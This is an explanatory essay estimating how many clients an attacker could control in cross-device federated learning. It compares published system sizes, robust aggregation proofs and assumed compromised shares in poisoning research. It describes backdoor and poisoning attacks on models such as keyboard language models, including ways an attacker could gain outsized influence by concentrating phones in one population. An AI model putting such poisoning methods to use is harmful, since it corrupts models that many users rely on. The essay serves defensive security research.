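# How many clients could an attacker plausibly control in cross-device federated learning?

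## How cross-device federated learning works and what a compromised share measures

Federated learning trains a machine learning model on data that stays on the devices where people produced it. The company running the training sends the model to those devices, each device trains it briefly on its own data, and a central server combines the results into one improved model. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, date the method to work at Google in 2016 and list its later uses on Android, including next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies. Apple has also used it to train models for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. In cross-device federated learning, the participants, called clients, are consumer devices, usually phones, and can number from a few thousand to billions.

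The server never sees the data that a client trained on, and the company knows little about who is holding the phone. Anyone who controls some of the phones can therefore have them send back harmful results, which researchers call poisoning. An untargeted attack tries to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack leaves the model working normally except on inputs that the attacker has chosen. The effect of either attack depends heavily on the share of clients the attacker controls, and papers differ widely on how large that share could be. Papers on poisoning commonly assume 10 to 50 percent. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, puts the realistic ceiling at around 0.1 percent. Interpreting either figure requires knowing what it is a percentage of, which depends on how the training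 runs.

### A training round

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's software for Android phones, is still the fullest public account of a working system. Training proceeds in rounds. A phone starts its training job only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as home Wi-Fi. It then contacts the server to signal that it is ready to work on a particular model. Tens of thousands of phones may do this within one time window. The server picks a few hundred of them at random and tells the others when to try again.

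The chosen phones receive the current model and training instructions. Each one trains the model on its own stored data and sends back the change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server waits until enough updates have arrived, averages them, and applies the average to the shared model. If too few phones report in time, it abandons the round. Between 6 and 10 percent of phones drop out on average, so the server usually starts with 130 percent of the number it needs and ignores the ones that report late. Training an early next-word model for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each over five days and involved 1.5 million users.

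Shejwalkar and colleagues write the same procedure in symbols. Call the number of clients in the population N and the number selected in one round, the cohort, n. At round t the server sends the model parameters θₜ to the n selected clients. Client k trains from that starting point, arrives at its own parameters, and returns the difference Δₖ between those and θₜ. With plain averaging, the new model is

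θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where η is a step size that the server sets. Each client supplies one of the n terms in the sum. Nothing in the formula limits how large a term may be, though, so a client that multiplies its update by 100 pulls on the model as hard as 100 clients would.

Deployed systems often limit the length of each update. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm in which each phone shrinks any update longer than a fixed length to that length, and the server then adds random noise to the total. The limit is meant to protect privacy, but it also caps how much any one phone can affect the total. Because the phone does the shrinking, the limit binds an attacker who has only tampered with the data, but one who has replaced the software could skip it unless the server also enforces it.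 Two of the Gboard models also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot simply measure each one.

A compromised share counts clients, but their influence over the model also depends on how the server weights their updates, and it can be much larger or smaller than the share suggests. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built at Meta that weights each update by the number of examples the client trained on. Under such a rule, one client with 100 times the usual amount of data in a cohort of 1,000 would carry about 9 percent of the total weight.

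PAPAYA can also train without rounds. In its asynchronous mode, phones start and finish whenever they can, with up to 1,300 training at once in a typical experiment, and the server changes the model after every 100 updates it receives. Those 100 updates are the nearest equivalent to a cohort. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system, in which selection happens on the device. The phone downloads a list of open tasks and draws one at random, with odds that Apple sets centrally. Aggregation starts once a preset number of updates has arrived.

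### What an attacker needs access to

Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the phone the attacker must control. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the data on the client, and the company's unmodified software trains on it. For a keyboard model, the attacker might only need to enter a lot of text that nobody would naturally write. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the software and can send any update.

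The second kind of access is much harder to get but much more useful. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a data poisoner can't see the model in training. The phone uses a separate model for its predictions, so the keyboard's suggestions reveal nothing about the current state of the training, and the attacker has to prepare the bad data in advance. A model poisoner must first get past Android's protections, but then sees the current parameters every time the server selects one of the compromised phones, and can adjust the attack as training goes on.

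Mathematics also limits what a data poisoner can do. For example, the function max(x, y) returns the larger of two numbers, and its gradient with respect to either input, which training uses to decide which way to adjust, is always 0 or 1. No training data can produce a gradient of 50 there, but a model poisoner can simply report 50. Shejwalkar and colleagues give two ceilings because data poisoning can reach more clients but gives the attacker less control over each client's update. Their ceiling is 0.1 percent for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning.

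Both attacks use compromised clients, meaning real phones that the attacker owns or controls. A fake client is a simulated participant with no real user behind it. Fake clients enlarge the population they join, so F fakes among N real clients make up F / (N + F) of the total. To control 10 percent of a population that began with three million real phones, an attacker would need 300,000 compromised clients or about 333,000 fake ones. Controlling half would take 1.5 million compromised clients or 3 million fake ones.

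The larger difference is in the defence. Google's system uses Android's attestation, in which a device proves to a server that its hardware and software are genuine, and Apple's system has a similar mechanism. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude fake clients from their analysis, arguing that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix its attestation before deploying federated learning. That exclusion is reasonable, but it means their low percentages hold only if attestation works. Bonawitz and colleagues claim only that attestation gives "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices, and they exclude content farms that use uncompromised phones to steer a model. Those phones would pass attestation because their hardware and software are genuine.

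A recent change at Google may narrow the gap between the two kinds of poisoning. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data once instead of computing updates. The server does all the training inside trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor whose software outsiders can verify, so an attacker with full control of a phone could still upload invented data but could no longer send the server an arbitrary update. For models trained this way, the remaining threat looks like data poisoning by an attacker with more control over the data than usual.

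### Four meanings of "10 percent of clients"

The phrase has at least four readings: 10 percent of the phones that have the app installed, of the phones eligible to train, of the population of one model, or of the cohort in one round. Published figures for these groups differ by factors of tens to hundreds of thousands.

Counting every installation as a client gives the largest population. Shejwalkar and colleagues put Gboard's installations at about a billion, a figure from 2021, and observe that an attacker with 25 percent of clients would then control 250 million Android phones. This makes the attacker's task look harder than it is, because no published Gboard model trains on anything close to a billion phones.

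Eligibility rules then exclude most installations. Google, Apple and Meta all require a device to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network. Google's 2019 system also required a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory, and Apple admits only devices whose owners have opted into its data collection programme. The phone must also hold suitable data. When Daly and colleagues looked at available devices that had not uploaded anything before training began, the vast majority had none.

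Any count of eligible devices also needs a time span. In 2019 Google's system handled roughly 10 million daily active devices across several apps, with at most about 10,000 taking part at once. For a population centred on the United States, the number taking part varied fourfold between the quietest and busiest hours. Phone traces that researchers use for simulations also show that only some devices are available at a given time. In the trace used in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* (2026), most devices are charging and on Wi-Fi less than 40 percent of the time. In the trace used in *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* (2026), only about 10 to 22 percent of devices are available. The count is higher over several weeks because different phones become available at different times. Daly and colleagues counted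 35.5 million distinct available devices in 38 days for a single Japanese Gboard model.

The third reading, the population of one model, matters most for an attacker. Bonawitz and colleagues define a population by the learning problem, so one app can have many populations. Gboard divides its users by language and country, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the resulting populations range from 0.83 million phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil. They put German in Germany at 3.24 million and Italian in Italy at 3.32 million. Google cannot measure these populations exactly because phones come and go too much. Meta instead trained its next-word model on a single population of nearly 100 million Android phones.

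Cohorts are tiny by comparison. Google's 2019 system used a few hundred phones per round. The Gboard models of 2023 needed at least 6,500, and the 2026 models use the same number, because larger cohorts allow stronger privacy guarantees. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports offline simulations in which 5,000 to 10,000 devices per round worked well for an Apple model that chooses which app should answer a spoken request.

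| What the percentage refers to | Published size | 10 percent of it | 100,000 phones as a share of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard installations | about 1 billion | 100 million | 0.01% | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
| Devices available for the Japanese Gboard model over 38 days | 35.5 million | 3.55 million | 0.28% | Daly and colleagues |
| Population of Meta's next-word model | nearly 100 million | nearly 10 million | 0.1% | Huba and colleagues |
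| Population of Gboard's model for Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.66 million | 0.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| Population of Gboard's model for Germany | 3.24 million | 324,000 | 3.1% | Xu and colleagues |
| Population of Gboard's model for Portugal | 0.83 million | 83,000 | 12% | Xu and colleagues |
| One Gboard cohort | 6,500 | 650 | depends on the population | Xu and colleagues |

The largest gaps in the published record are at Apple and Meta. The paper by Ji and colleagues has "ABSOLUTE NUMBER", apparently a placeholder, where it should give the number of devices with usable data. Its figure of about 15 million devices refers to a test of the finished model, so it doesn't establish how many phones trained it. *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta* (Aketi and Srinivas, 2025) cites billions of devices for a system that collects statistics, but for training it reports the speed of a simulator. Estimates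 of an attacker's reach therefore rely mostly on data from one keyboard app.

Confusing a share of the cohort with a share of the population can hide how many clients an attacker needs. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that many attack papers place a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, although a real server selects clients at random. In its example, the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, and an attacker who wants a 99 percent chance of controlling at least four of those 10 has to compromise 71 of the 100. A paper that assumes four attackers in every round therefore appears to give the attacker 40 percent of the clients, but in effect gives the attacker most of the population.

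That gap arises largely because the cohort is small, so its compromised share varies a lot by chance. The gap nearly disappears at Gboard's cohort size. If 3.3 percent of a large population is compromised, a random cohort of 6,500 will contain about 215 compromised phones, with a standard deviation of around 14, so the cohort's share stays close to the population's from round to round. The population share is therefore the number to estimate for systems with large cohorts, and "compromised share" (M) refers to it from here on.

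### What happens when the phones are concentrated

An attacker who controls 100,000 phones with Gboard installed would hold 0.01 percent of a billion installations, equal to the lowest expert ceiling. If those phones are spread evenly over all installations, a model with a population of three million will include about 300 of them, also 0.01 percent. A cohort of 6,500 would contain 0.65 compromised phones on average.

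Now suppose all 100,000 phones belong to that one population, for instance because the attacker bought or infected them in a single country. Their share rises more than 300-fold, to 3.3 percent, and an average cohort contains more than 200 of them. In Gboard's Portuguese population, the same phones would make up 12 percent, which is within the range that attack papers assume and critics call unrealistic.

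To concentrate compromised phones in one population, an attacker needs phones that actually have the right language and location and that meet the conditions for training. Most phones in a worldwide collection of hijacked devices will fall outside any given small population. An attacker who does target one gains influence over only the Gboard model for that language and country. Still, an attacker's share of all installations does not rule out a much higher share of the phones training a particular model.

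### Why phones that never leave the charger count for more

The server is more likely to pick phones that are available for more of the day, whereas the arithmetic so far has assumed that it is equally likely to pick any phone in the population. An ordinary phone spends most of the day in a pocket or in use, but a phone kept on a shelf, always plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi, is available at every hour, including those when few others are.

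If compromised phones are always available and honest ones are available a fraction a of the time, a compromised share M of the population makes up M / (M + (1 − M) · a) of the phones the server can choose from. If honest phones are available 10 to 22 percent of the time, as in the phone trace above, a compromised 1 percent of the population makes up roughly 4 to 9 percent of the available phones.

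Daly and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice. Under Google's older system, the server was more likely to select devices that were available more often or at unpopular times. Of the 35.5 million devices available for the Japanese model, 20.5 million never received work, 6.5 million received work but never finished it, and 8.5 million contributed. If all of an attacker's phones were among those contributors, the attacker's share would be about 4.2 times what a count of available devices suggests. For example, 100,000 phones would be 1.2 percent of contributing devices, compared with 0.28 percent of available devices.

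Fast devices give an attacker a further, smaller advantage. In operating data from the appendix to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, 75 percent of training sessions ended in a successful upload, while 22 percent finished too late and the server rejected the result. A fast phone on a good connection would get about a third more updates accepted than average for the same number of selections. Huba and colleagues confirmed that selecting surplus phones and dropping the slowest skews the sample towards fast devices, and found no such skew in PAPAYA's asynchronous mode. Chen and colleagues note that some attacks need extra computation and so risk missing the deadline.

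Limits on repeat participation restrict how much an attacker can gain from compromised phones that participate more often than average. In the Gboard training that Xu and colleagues describe, a phone that has contributed must wait two to six days, depending on the model, before contributing again. The German model trained for 930 rounds of at least 6,500 phones, or about six million contributions, an average of 1.9 per phone in the population. No phone contributed more than four times. As a rough upper limit, 100,000 compromised phones (3.1 percent of the population) would supply 400,000 of the six million updates, or 6.6 percent, if each contributed four times.

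The same calculation gives a ceiling of about five and a half times the equal share for English in India, where phones waited four days, and almost no advantage for Spanish in Spain, where they waited six. The longer wait only partly explains the difference. When a small population trains for many rounds, there is also less room for any phone to participate more often than the others. PAPAYA's software also records each phone's past participation to make selection fairer.

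Google's newer system removes most of the advantage of spending more time on the charger. Because phones upload their data before training starts, the server can schedule the uploads so that each is used about equally often. For the Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in roughly six days and used them all. A phone that was on the charger for one night counts as much as one that was there all week. At that scale, 100,000 compromised phones would make up 0.56 percent of the training set. More time on the charger still helps an attacker ensure that every compromised phone uploads its data, but it makes no difference after the upload.

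## The shares that attack and defence papers assume

The high shares in the literature go back to proofs about how many hostile participants a training system can tolerate. Plain averaging tolerates none. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that when a server averages updates from n machines, a single machine can dictate the result. Suppose an attacker controls one machine, knows what the others will send, and wants the average to equal some vector U. The attacker sends n times U minus the sum of the other updates, which makes the average exactly U. The same method works against any weighted average that gives the attacker's machine nonzero weight.

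The proof covers distributed training in general, including inside a data centre. Blanchard and colleagues call the misbehaving machines Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may do anything, because it is faulty or an attacker controls it. They allow the Byzantine machines to know the aggregation rule, see every honest update and work together. A rule that withstands such an opponent also withstands a weaker one, so the result doesn't depend on guessing what attackers can do.

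### Why the guarantees stop at one half

A server can resist a minority of compromised clients by following the majority, most simply by taking the median of the values they send. Suppose three honest clients send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two compromised clients each send 100. The average is about 41, but the median is 1.2. As long as honest clients outnumber compromised ones, the median lies within the range of the honest values. If the attacker takes over one of the honest clients and makes it send 100 too, the median becomes 100.

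More elaborate rules have the same limit if they rely only on the updates. When half the clients send one thing and half send another, the server can't tell from the updates which half is honest. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that a compromised majority can define the behaviour that the server treats as normal. To get past the limit, a server needs other information, such as a small trusted dataset for checking each update. One half is therefore the upper limit for a majority-based defence, and researchers who want to know whether a defence performs as its proof predicts test it at shares approaching one half.

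Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, applies the majority idea to whole updates. The server chooses how many compromised clients, f, to tolerate out of n. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances to them. It then uses only the update with the smallest total. Krum ignores distant updates because otherwise one attacker could send an extreme update to drag the centre of the group away, and another could place its update at the new centre. Krum's guarantee holds when 2f + 2 < n, which allows up to 48 compromised clients out of 100, or 3 out of 10.

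The guarantee is weaker than those figures suggest because it also requires honest updates to agree closely with one another, and more closely as the number of compromised clients grows. With 100 clients, the typical error in an honest update must be less than about 1/14 of the length of the true gradient if one client is compromised, 1/36 if 20 are, and 1/346 if 48 are. The proof also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution, but the data on different people's phones is distributed differently.

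*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later raised the limit to one half, using a slightly modified Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates. Its guarantee holds whenever fewer than half the clients are compromised, and it limits the distance between the server's result and the honest average to a multiple of the largest distance between any two honest updates. When the rule picks a single update out of 100, that multiple is about 2.1 with 10 compromised clients and about 6 with 49.

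The trimmed mean, another standard rule, works on one parameter at a time. The server sorts the clients' values, drops the same fixed fraction from the top and bottom, and averages the rest. To cover 20 compromised clients out of 100, it drops the 20 highest and 20 lowest values and averages the other 60. The fraction dropped from each end must be below one half, or no values would remain. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed this rule and the median, and gave federated learning on phones and personal computers as one reason they are needed.

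All of these proofs take the number of compromised clients as given. They show what would happen if an attacker controlled 48 clients out of 100, but not whether an attacker could control that many.

### The range in earlier papers

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared this literature with deployed systems and found that earlier papers on untargeted attacks assumed that 20 to 50 percent of clients were compromised. Attack papers assumed up to 25 percent and defence papers up to 50 percent. The simulations had only 50 to 100 clients, and the server selected all of them in every round. The comparison covers five prominent papers, including the one that introduced Krum and an earlier attack paper by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr themselves, so it is not a random sample of the field.

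Such simulations look more like cross-silo federated learning, in which up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train a model together and all take part in every round. In a group of 50 to 100, an attacker with a 20 percent share controls 10 to 20 clients.

In a later and larger survey, *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) examined 50 papers on defences that they describe as "top-tier". They list all 50 in an appendix but give no other criterion for choosing them, so the survey's percentages may not hold for the whole field. Only 24 percent of the papers used a cross-device setting. About half gave every client data from the same distribution, and about 40 percent tested only simple attacks, such as sending random noise. Around 30 percent relied entirely on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that models learn so easily that attacks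 do little damage. About 40 percent trained with a slow algorithm, which gives an attacker more rounds to do harm.

The survey sorts papers by dataset, data distribution, training algorithm, type of federated learning, attack and evaluation method. It does not record what share of clients each paper assumed was compromised, so it can't show how many of the 50 used 10, 20 or 50 percent.

In most of their own experiments, Khan and colleagues set the share at 20 percent, which meant 20 compromised clients out of 100, or 60 out of 300. They call this share "a common benchmark" and cite four earlier papers that used it, although two of the survey's co-authors, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, had criticised such shares in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Khan and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their one large simulation, with roughly 300,000 clients, where 20 percent would be 60,000 devices. They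 call control of that many impractical, and also ran the simulation at lower shares. Still, they defend small experiments as a fair representation of cross-silo systems, which are in wide use.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

The criticism has not much changed the shares that papers assume. *OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model with up to 30 percent malicious clients as "realistic". Its clients are ten simulated hospitals, so 30 percent means three hospitals. It also counts poor imaging equipment and a shortage of labelled data among the causes of bad updates. It is easy to imagine three out of ten hospitals having some such problem, but that has little to do with an attacker taking over 30 percent of the phones in a country.

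*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) makes a claim that does cover phones. It states that a successful attack on a real system typically requires around 20 percent of clients, or about 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants. It cites two earlier attack papers for this, both among the four that Khan and colleagues cite for 20 percent as a benchmark. *XFED* therefore presents a common experimental setting as a requirement for real attacks. The cited experiments also varied the share to see how the damage changed, so 20 percent was not a measured threshold.

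Mouri and colleagues use 20 percent as their default as well. Most of their simulations are small and cross-silo, with 40 clients for one dataset and 50 for another. They also simulate a population of 50,000 clients, from which the server picks 500 per round. In one set of tests they vary the share from 1 to 30 percent.

The defence that Shome and Eiers published in September 2026 assumes only that compromised clients are a minority. It compresses each client's update and gives less weight to updates that the compression distorts in unusual ways. Unlike Krum, it doesn't need the number of compromised clients as an input. In the main tests, 9 of the 25 clients (36 percent) were malicious, and all clients had data from the same distribution.

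Research on backdoor attacks has a similar convention, but the assumed share is lower. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, with a stated focus on practical constraints. It assumes that the attacker compromises 10 percent of all clients. The paper criticises earlier work for unrealistic assumptions, including attackers who must coordinate constantly and servers that hold clean data, but it does not list the compromised share among them. The benchmark's server does select clients at random, which is closer to practice than placing attackers in every round.

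With a fixed percentage, the number of clients an attacker must control also depends heavily on the dataset. At 10 percent, the attacker needs 10 of the 100 clients in BackFed's smallest setting, but would need about 66,000 in its largest dataset, which contains posts from 660,120 users.

| Source | Clients in the simulations | Compromised share | Compromised clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier untargeted work, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues | 50 to 100 | 20–50% | 10 to 50 |
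| Khan and colleagues, main experiments | 100 or 300 | 20% | 20 or 60 |
| Karami and colleagues | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Dao and colleagues | 100 to 660,120 | 10% | 10 to about 66,000 |
| Mouri and colleagues, two of their settings | 50 or 50,000 | 20% | 10 or 10,000 |
| Shome and Eiers | 25 | 36% | 9 |

### Why the assumed shares stay high

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the high shares mainly to an interest in worst cases. They add that untargeted attacks are hard to pull off under realistic conditions. That gives researchers another reason to avoid low shares, because they may then have little damage to report in an attack paper or to repair in a defence paper.

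The number of simulated clients also limits how small a share an experiment can represent. With 100 clients, the smallest share is 1 percent, and with ten hospitals it is 10 percent. A share of 0.1 percent requires at least 1,000 clients, and 0.01 percent requires at least 10,000.

Adding clients to the population solves only part of the problem if the cohort stays small. If 0.1 percent of a large population is compromised and the server draws 50 clients per round, only about 5 percent of rounds will include any compromised client. Khan and colleagues' large simulation used cohorts of 50 for 1,500 rounds, so at that share it would contain about 75 harmful updates out of 75,000. A Gboard cohort of 6,500 would contain about six or seven per round. The attacker's average influence is the same in both cases, but with the smaller cohort it is concentrated in a few rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues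 report that cohort size made no difference to robustness, although their cross-device simulations used cohorts of only 25 to 50.

Small shares are also hard to detect against ordinary noise. For a mathematically well-behaved class of training problems, Yin and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule can push the error below the order of

(α + 1/√n) / √s

where α is the compromised share, n is the number of clients, all of which take part, and s is the number of examples each client holds. The α term is the attacker's unavoidable effect, and the 1/√n term is the noise that remains after averaging over honest clients. With 100 clients, 1/√n is 10 percent, so the noise is about as large as the unavoidable effect of a 10 percent compromised share. With 6,500 clients, the two are equal at about 1.2 percent. The formula leaves out constants, so these figures are only rough, but they suggest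 that a simulation with 100 clients is a poor instrument for studying a share of 0.1 percent.

Some defences can't run in a cross-device setting. Khan and colleagues examined two, FLDetector and FedRecover, that judge or reconstruct a client's updates from its earlier ones. A phone that takes part in only a few rounds doesn't provide enough history. Researchers can therefore test these defences only where the same clients keep returning, which in practice means small groups of clients.

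Papers also reuse earlier shares to keep their results comparable, which is the reason Khan and colleagues give for keeping 20 percent. Dao and colleagues found that papers on backdoors differ in the number of attackers, the share of clients they control and how often the server selects them. In some experiments the attacker appears in a single round, in others at fixed intervals, and in others in every round over a long period. A common setting lets researchers tell which of two defences works better, but it also keeps an old number in use whether or not anyone has evidence for it.

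### The case for assuming the worst

Any estimate of how many phones an attacker could control is a forecast, because attackers will adapt to whatever the company does. A new flaw in Android could make the estimate wrong by a factor of 100 overnight. A defence that works against any minority of compromised clients would not need revising, and the company would not have to know how many of its clients are compromised. An attacker can also concentrate phones in one small population, so a company that designed its defences around the attacker's share of all installations could be badly exposed.

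Random selection is another reason to leave a wide margin. Krum's guarantee applies to the clients in a single round, and with a cohort of 10 it tolerates at most three compromised clients. If 10 percent of a large population is compromised, a cohort will include four or more compromised clients in about 1.3 percent of rounds. The guarantee would then fail in roughly 13 of every 1,000 rounds, even though the compromised share of the population is far below one half. This variation hardly matters at Gboard's cohort size, but many systems may use smaller cohorts.

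High shares are also more plausible for faults than for attacks. A faulty app update could make a large fraction of phones send bad updates at once, without any attacker. Blanchard and colleagues considered failures of this general kind as well as malice, and their proof covers both. High shares are also plausible among a handful of hospitals, where two or three bad participants make up 20 or 30 percent.

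These are good reasons to test a defence at high shares. If it holds at 30 percent, a company can usually expect it to hold at 0.1 percent. But an attack that ruins a model when the attacker controls 20 percent of clients may have almost no effect at 0.1 percent, so its success at the higher share is not evidence that deployed systems are at risk. Similarly, Shejwalkar and colleagues grant that worst-case assumptions are interesting in theory, but argue that conclusions drawn from them do not apply to production systems.

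The experiments by Mouri and colleagues do not support their broad conclusion that federated learning systems are "substantially less secure than previously believed". Their attack does remove one practical obstacle, the need for a botnet that exchanges messages during training, because each compromised phone works out its own harmful update from the models it has received. They suggest that malware could spread to phones running Gboard through unknown software flaws, malicious apps or tampered updates, then gain deep control of each phone and alter what it sends to the server. However, the attacker still has to take over each phone. Mouri and colleagues cite real malware, including Triada and Joker, as precedents for the method, but these do not establish that it could reach 20 percent of a population.

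A high share of attackers does not guarantee a severe test of a defence. A test in which 20 percent of clients send random noise on MNIST combines a high share with a weak attack and an easy dataset. Khan and colleagues found that compromising 20 percent of clients reduced the trimmed mean's accuracy on MNIST by less than one percentage point when they used a fast training algorithm, and by far more on harder datasets. A defence can also do worse against fewer attackers. Mouri and colleagues report that FoolsGold, which looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike, did poorly against a few attackers, improved as their number rose, and then got worse again. Testing it only at 20 percent would miss its weakness at low shares.

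Defending against the worst case can also reduce accuracy, add computation and weaken privacy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6 percent accuracy and Krum only 46.9 percent, because Krum discards all but one update per round. The trimmed mean matched plain averaging, and Multi-Krum came within half a percentage point. But Krum and Multi-Krum must compare every pair of updates, about 21 million pairs for a cohort of 6,500, and all three defences need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. A company that adopted one of them might have to give up some privacy protection for its users. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely an attacker is to control a damaging share of clients, which a worst-case analysis doesn't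 estimate.

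## Expert estimates of a realistic share

The best-known estimate of how many clients an attacker could really control comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who put the limit at around 0.1 percent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning. They kept both figures in the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. In the text they give both as orders of magnitude ("on order of up to 0.1%"), which leaves room for 0.2 or 0.3 percent. In a table they list them as fixed limits, M ≤ 0.1% and M ≤ 0.01%, beside the 20 to 50 percent of earlier papers.

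These figures describe what an outsider using real phones could achieve, not how often attacks happen. Shejwalkar and colleagues accept that an insider at the app's maker might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but they exclude this case because such a person could probably take over the server as well. That is a fair reason to exclude an insider at the company that runs the training. It is a weaker reason to exclude an insider at a phone manufacturer, or at a firm whose code runs inside many other apps, who might control many phones without access to the server.

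### Why the two ceilings differ tenfold

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that a data poisoner can reach more phones than a model poisoner. A model poisoner has to break into each phone and keep control of it throughout training, while a data poisoner only has to corrupt the stored data once.

Anyone who can replace a phone's training software can also corrupt its data, so at least as many phones must be open to data poisoning as to model poisoning. But Shejwalkar and colleagues give no calculation for the factor of ten between the two groups. Houmansadr repeats the contrast between "few" and "many" compromised clients in the lecture slides *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, also without deriving a number.

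The true ratio probably depends on how the attacker gets the phones. Someone who buys phones can type anything into them, but has to root them and defeat attestation to poison model updates. If attestation works, this attacker can poison data on every phone but no model updates. Someone who infects other people's phones has to get around Android's separation of each app's data. Malware that can write into a keyboard's training data may already have most of the access that model poisoning needs, so the shares of phones open to data poisoning and model poisoning could be close. A third attacker might pay or persuade many people to type certain phrases, which could reach a large number of phones but wouldn't change the software on them.

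The higher ceiling may also understate a data poisoner's influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues allow each poisoned client to hold up to 100 times as much data as the average client. Under Meta's weighting rule, that could give 0.1 percent of clients about 9 percent of the total weight. The researchers recommend capping how much data each client may contribute, which would remove this advantage.

### The ceilings in phones

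The same percentages describe very different attackers, depending on the size of the population.

| Population | 0.01% (model poisoning) | 0.1% (data poisoning) | 25% (upper end of earlier attack papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 phones | 1,000 phones | 250,000 phones |
| 100 million | 10,000 phones | 100,000 phones | 25 million phones |
| 1 billion | 100,000 phones | 1 million phones | 250 million phones |

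Shejwalkar and colleagues base their argument on the bottom row, which matches Gboard's number of installations. Their objection to the earlier papers is convincing at that scale, where 25 percent of clients is 250 times their upper limit for data poisoning and 2,500 times their upper limit for model poisoning.

It is much less convincing in the top row, where the ceiling for model poisoning is 100 phones, which one person could buy. For Gboard's Portuguese population of 0.83 million, the ceilings are 83 phones for model poisoning and 830 for data poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply the same percentages to populations from about a thousand clients to ten billion. In a population of a thousand, 0.01 percent is a tenth of a phone, so a single phone would be ten times the limit.

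A percentage ceiling for a large population also applies to a smaller one within it only if the compromised phones are spread evenly. Under the estimate, a data poisoner could control up to a million phones at Gboard's full scale. If 100,000 of those were in Gboard's German population, they would be about 31 times the ceiling there. The estimate is therefore most useful for very large populations, or for attackers who cannot choose where their phones are.

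### Where the numbers come from

For both percentages, Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a survey of the field and the notes from a 2020 Google workshop.

The chapter on attacks and failures in the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate how many devices an attacker could control, and neither 0.1 percent nor 0.01 percent appears in it. It describes attackers by how they introduce the attack, whether they can inspect the model, whether they can work together, how often they take part, and whether they can adapt, but not by the share of clients they control. The only compromised share in the discussion of attacks is 10 percent, from an experiment in which that many compromised devices were enough to plant a backdoor. The survey also notes that differential privacy, which limits each client's influence and adds noise, protects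 a model only against an attacker with a small number of devices.

The survey supports the reasoning behind the two ceilings. Avent and colleagues write that the number of clients able to carry out data poisoning "may be much higher" than the number able to carry out model poisoning, especially in cross-device systems. But they present this as a possibility, and say researchers still need to quantify the relationship between the two kinds of attack.

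Shejwalkar and colleagues cite the survey when they call an attacker who cannot see the model the most practical case, but the survey offers little support for that claim. In it, Avent and colleagues write that attackers in federated learning generally can see the model, because the server sends it to every participant. The two positions are compatible if Shejwalkar and colleagues mean someone who has only tampered with a phone's data, and Avent and colleagues mean someone who can read what the phone receives.

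The survey is a better source for the sizes of real systems. Avent and colleagues give a typical population as one million to ten billion devices, with 100,000 to 10 million taking part in training any one model. If the ceilings apply to the devices that take part, an attacker could control at most 10 to 1,000 phones for model poisoning and 100 to 10,000 for data poisoning.

The two percentages more likely come from the workshop than from the survey, whose chapter on attacks does not include them. The workshop took place on 30 and 31 July 2020, according to the website of the FLOW seminar, an online research series on federated learning. The workshop notes are a shared online document, not a published paper. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe this source as discussion among experts, but do not report how the experts arrived at the numbers, whether any of them disagreed, or what data they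 had seen.

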